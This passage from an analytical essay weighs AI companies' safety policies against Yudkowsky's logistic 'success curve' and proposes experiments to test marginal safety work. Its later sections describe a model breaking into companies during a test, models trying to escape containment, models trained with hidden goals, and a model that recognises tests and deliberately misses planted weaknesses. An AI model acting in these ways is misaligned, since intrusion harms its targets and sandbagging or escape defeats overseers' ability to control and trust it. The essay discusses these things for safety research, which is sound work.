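However, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. As Zinner points out, Anthropic's November finding about the threshold for automated research concerned models it expects to build, not its newest released model. A heavily redacted report on the released model alone would therefore not need outside review, even though the company believes it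 is about to enter the period for which it wrote the rule. Anthropic sometimes does more than its policy requires, as it did when METR reviewed the August report.

The developers also have to prevent misuse by customers, whom Yudkowsky's project did not have. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

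This safety goal is easier to check than most because Anthropic said in advance what it would compare the result with. But Anthropic also graded the result itself, and finding a jailbreak is only the first step towards preventing it.

Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI must examine their rivals' safeguards if they use those rivals' conduct to justify their own decisions. These rules conflict with closure, because the better each company hides its work, the less evidence the others have about its safeguards. Reviewers who work inside several companies could reduce this problem by confirming that a safeguard exists without revealing how a model works.

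Some of these demands come from legislators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on reporting safety incidents to outsiders, consulting external experts and managing the risk of harmful manipulation. These measures make sense for companies that sell powerful systems to the public and expect to keep doing so, but none of them would have helped a secret project to end the acute risk period.

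### Yudkowsky's success curve

Several of the old demands survive only in a weaker form, and whether that does any good depends on how safety effort turns into a chance of survival. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined that DeepMind closed its research, secured it, somehow acquired the right mindset and put trustworthy people in command. He guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" in that case, because humanity would start to leave the floor of the "logistic success curve". He gave no formula, but the standard logistic function is

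*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *P* is the chance of success and *x* measures how good the preparations are compared with how hard the problem is. At *x* = 0 the chance is 50%. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same improvement can matter very little or a great deal:

| Improvement in *x* | Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
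| −6 to −5 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 to 0 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 to 3 | 88% | 95% | 7.2 |
| 5 to 6 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

The step from −1 to 0 adds about 55 times as much to the chance of success as the step from −6 to −5. This helps explain why Yudkowsky tended to rate projects as simply adequate or not adequate. If every project is near the bottom of the scale, a slightly better one still almost certainly fails.

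The curve also affects which kind of effort is worthwhile. Suppose people at *x* = −6 can choose between a certain improvement of 1 and a long shot with a 20% chance of an improvement of 5. Both improve *x* by 1 on average, but the certain improvement gives a 0.67% chance of success and the long shot gives about 5.6%. At *x* = 0 the certain improvement is better, with a 73% chance of success compared with 60% for the long shot. Someone who believes that humanity is near the bottom of the curve should therefore prefer to attempt something drastic, such as an international halt, even if it will probably fail, while someone who believes the odds are about even should prefer reliable improvements.

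A project must be good enough on all six of Yudkowsky's dimensions, which makes a low chance of success harder to raise. Suppose each dimension succeeds or fails independently. If five have a 90% chance of being good enough and alignment mindset has a 1% chance, the project succeeds about 0.6% of the time. Perfecting the other five raises this only to 1%, whereas raising alignment mindset to 10% gives about 6%. Yudkowsky called the difficulty of that dimension "the real killer". On this view, companies have made most of their progress on the dimensions that add least to the chance of success.

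### The value of small steps

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has explicitly rejected the view that developers must either adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone now plans or face almost certain disaster. He wants to reduce risk on the margin, using the measures that reduce it most relative to their commercial cost. He fears that burdensome demands with little benefit would lead staff to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and would turn people against safety work in general. He does not claim that voluntary policies can make the risk very low.

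Karnofsky's position is compatible with the same curve. He has put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90%. If avoiding that outcome counts as success, the pessimistic end of his range is a 10% chance of success, or *x* of about −2.2. One step from there raises the chance to about 23%, roughly 30 times the gain from moving from −6 to −5. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could agree on the formula and still disagree about how much small steps help, because they disagree about where humanity is on the curve.

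Uncertainty about the starting point also favours small steps. If *x* is equally likely to be −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6, the average chance of success is 50%. One step in every case raises the average to about 57%, and a second raises it to about 63%. Under this uncertainty, safety work brings fairly steady returns, even though each possible world follows Yudkowsky's curve. Dismissing small steps requires confidence that *x* is near one of the ends.

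Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. If the industry were already near that upper end, further precautions would again bring only small gains, but his call for a slowdown suggests he doesn't think it is.

Even near the floor, the step from −6 to −5 adds about 0.42 percentage points to the probability of success, which for a world of eight billion people is an expected saving of roughly 34 million lives. In his 2022 post *Death with Dignity*, Yudkowsky despaired of humanity's chances but urged people to keep improving them, and he measured the improvement in log odds. The odds of success are *P*/(1 − *P*), and their natural logarithm is *x*. Every step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so by this measure going from 0.25% to 0.67% counts as much as going from 27%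 to 50%.

Log odds show how small steps add up, though they do not make these two steps equally good for the people whose lives depend on them. If six people each contribute one step, the chance rises from 0.25% to 50%, but it is still below 5% after the first three. Someone who judged each contribution only by its immediate effect would have discouraged those three people, and the group would never have reached the later steps, which raise the chance much more.

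A weaker version of a demand is therefore worth having on either view, provided that it moves *x* upwards and does not prevent something better. Some demands keep more of their value than others when weakened. Security that stops criminals but not states still prevents some attacks with stolen models, whatever happens later, and each extra month of preparation gives researchers another month of work. But if the danger is a state that steals the weights during the critical year, security just below the necessary level may add almost nothing. A weak safety argument can even do harm if it leads a board to continue when it would otherwise have stopped because of uncertainty.

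### Evidence that could separate the two pictures

The incidents of 2026 are consistent with both views. KTVU reports that when Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, it guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. A supporter of marginal improvements sees ordinary faults that people can fix one by one, while a pessimist sees that the model needed only one fault to get in and expects stronger models to find whatever faults remain.

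Both could be right at different times, because the same repairs can help a lot against one model and very little against a stronger one. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses and a model has a 1% chance of finding each one, independently. The model finds none of them, and the system holds, about 37% of the time. Fixing half of the weaknesses raises this to about 61%. Now suppose a stronger model has a 10% chance of finding each weakness. The system almost never holds, and fixing half of the weaknesses raises the chance only to about 0.5%. Engineers would have to fix 90 of the 100 to get back to about 35%.

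Developers could measure whether models get better at finding weaknesses in their containment gradually or suddenly. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment. It could plant known weaknesses in a copy of that containment and record what share each new model finds. If the share rises slowly, partial repairs will remain valuable for some time. A sudden jump would support Yudkowsky's view, at least for containment.

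Tests of alignment could work in a similar way. Anthropic plans to have adversarial teams test its methods for finding misaligned behaviour. One team could train models to have hidden goals, and others could look for those goals with one method, then two, then three. If the marginal view is right, each extra method should catch more of them. If the investigators find almost none until they combine nearly all their methods, weak versions of this work offer little protection. Repeating the experiment on stronger models would show whether the methods still work on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, which suggests that they may not, but a single model isn't enough to establish a trend.

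Political evidence also matters, because part of the case for modest standards is that they lead to better ones. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for legislation. The modest standards will have done more good than their content suggests if legislators tighten those laws as models become more dangerous, but they will have displaced stronger standards if companies cite the existing laws as a reason to oppose stricter ones.

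None of these experiments reproduces a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible, so a determined pessimist or optimist could discount them all. They may also become less reliable over time, because a model that can recognise a test and has a reason to look safe could deliberately miss planted weaknesses, making the share it finds seem to rise slowly. That is a good reason to run the experiments now, while models are probably still too weak to distort the results unnoticed.
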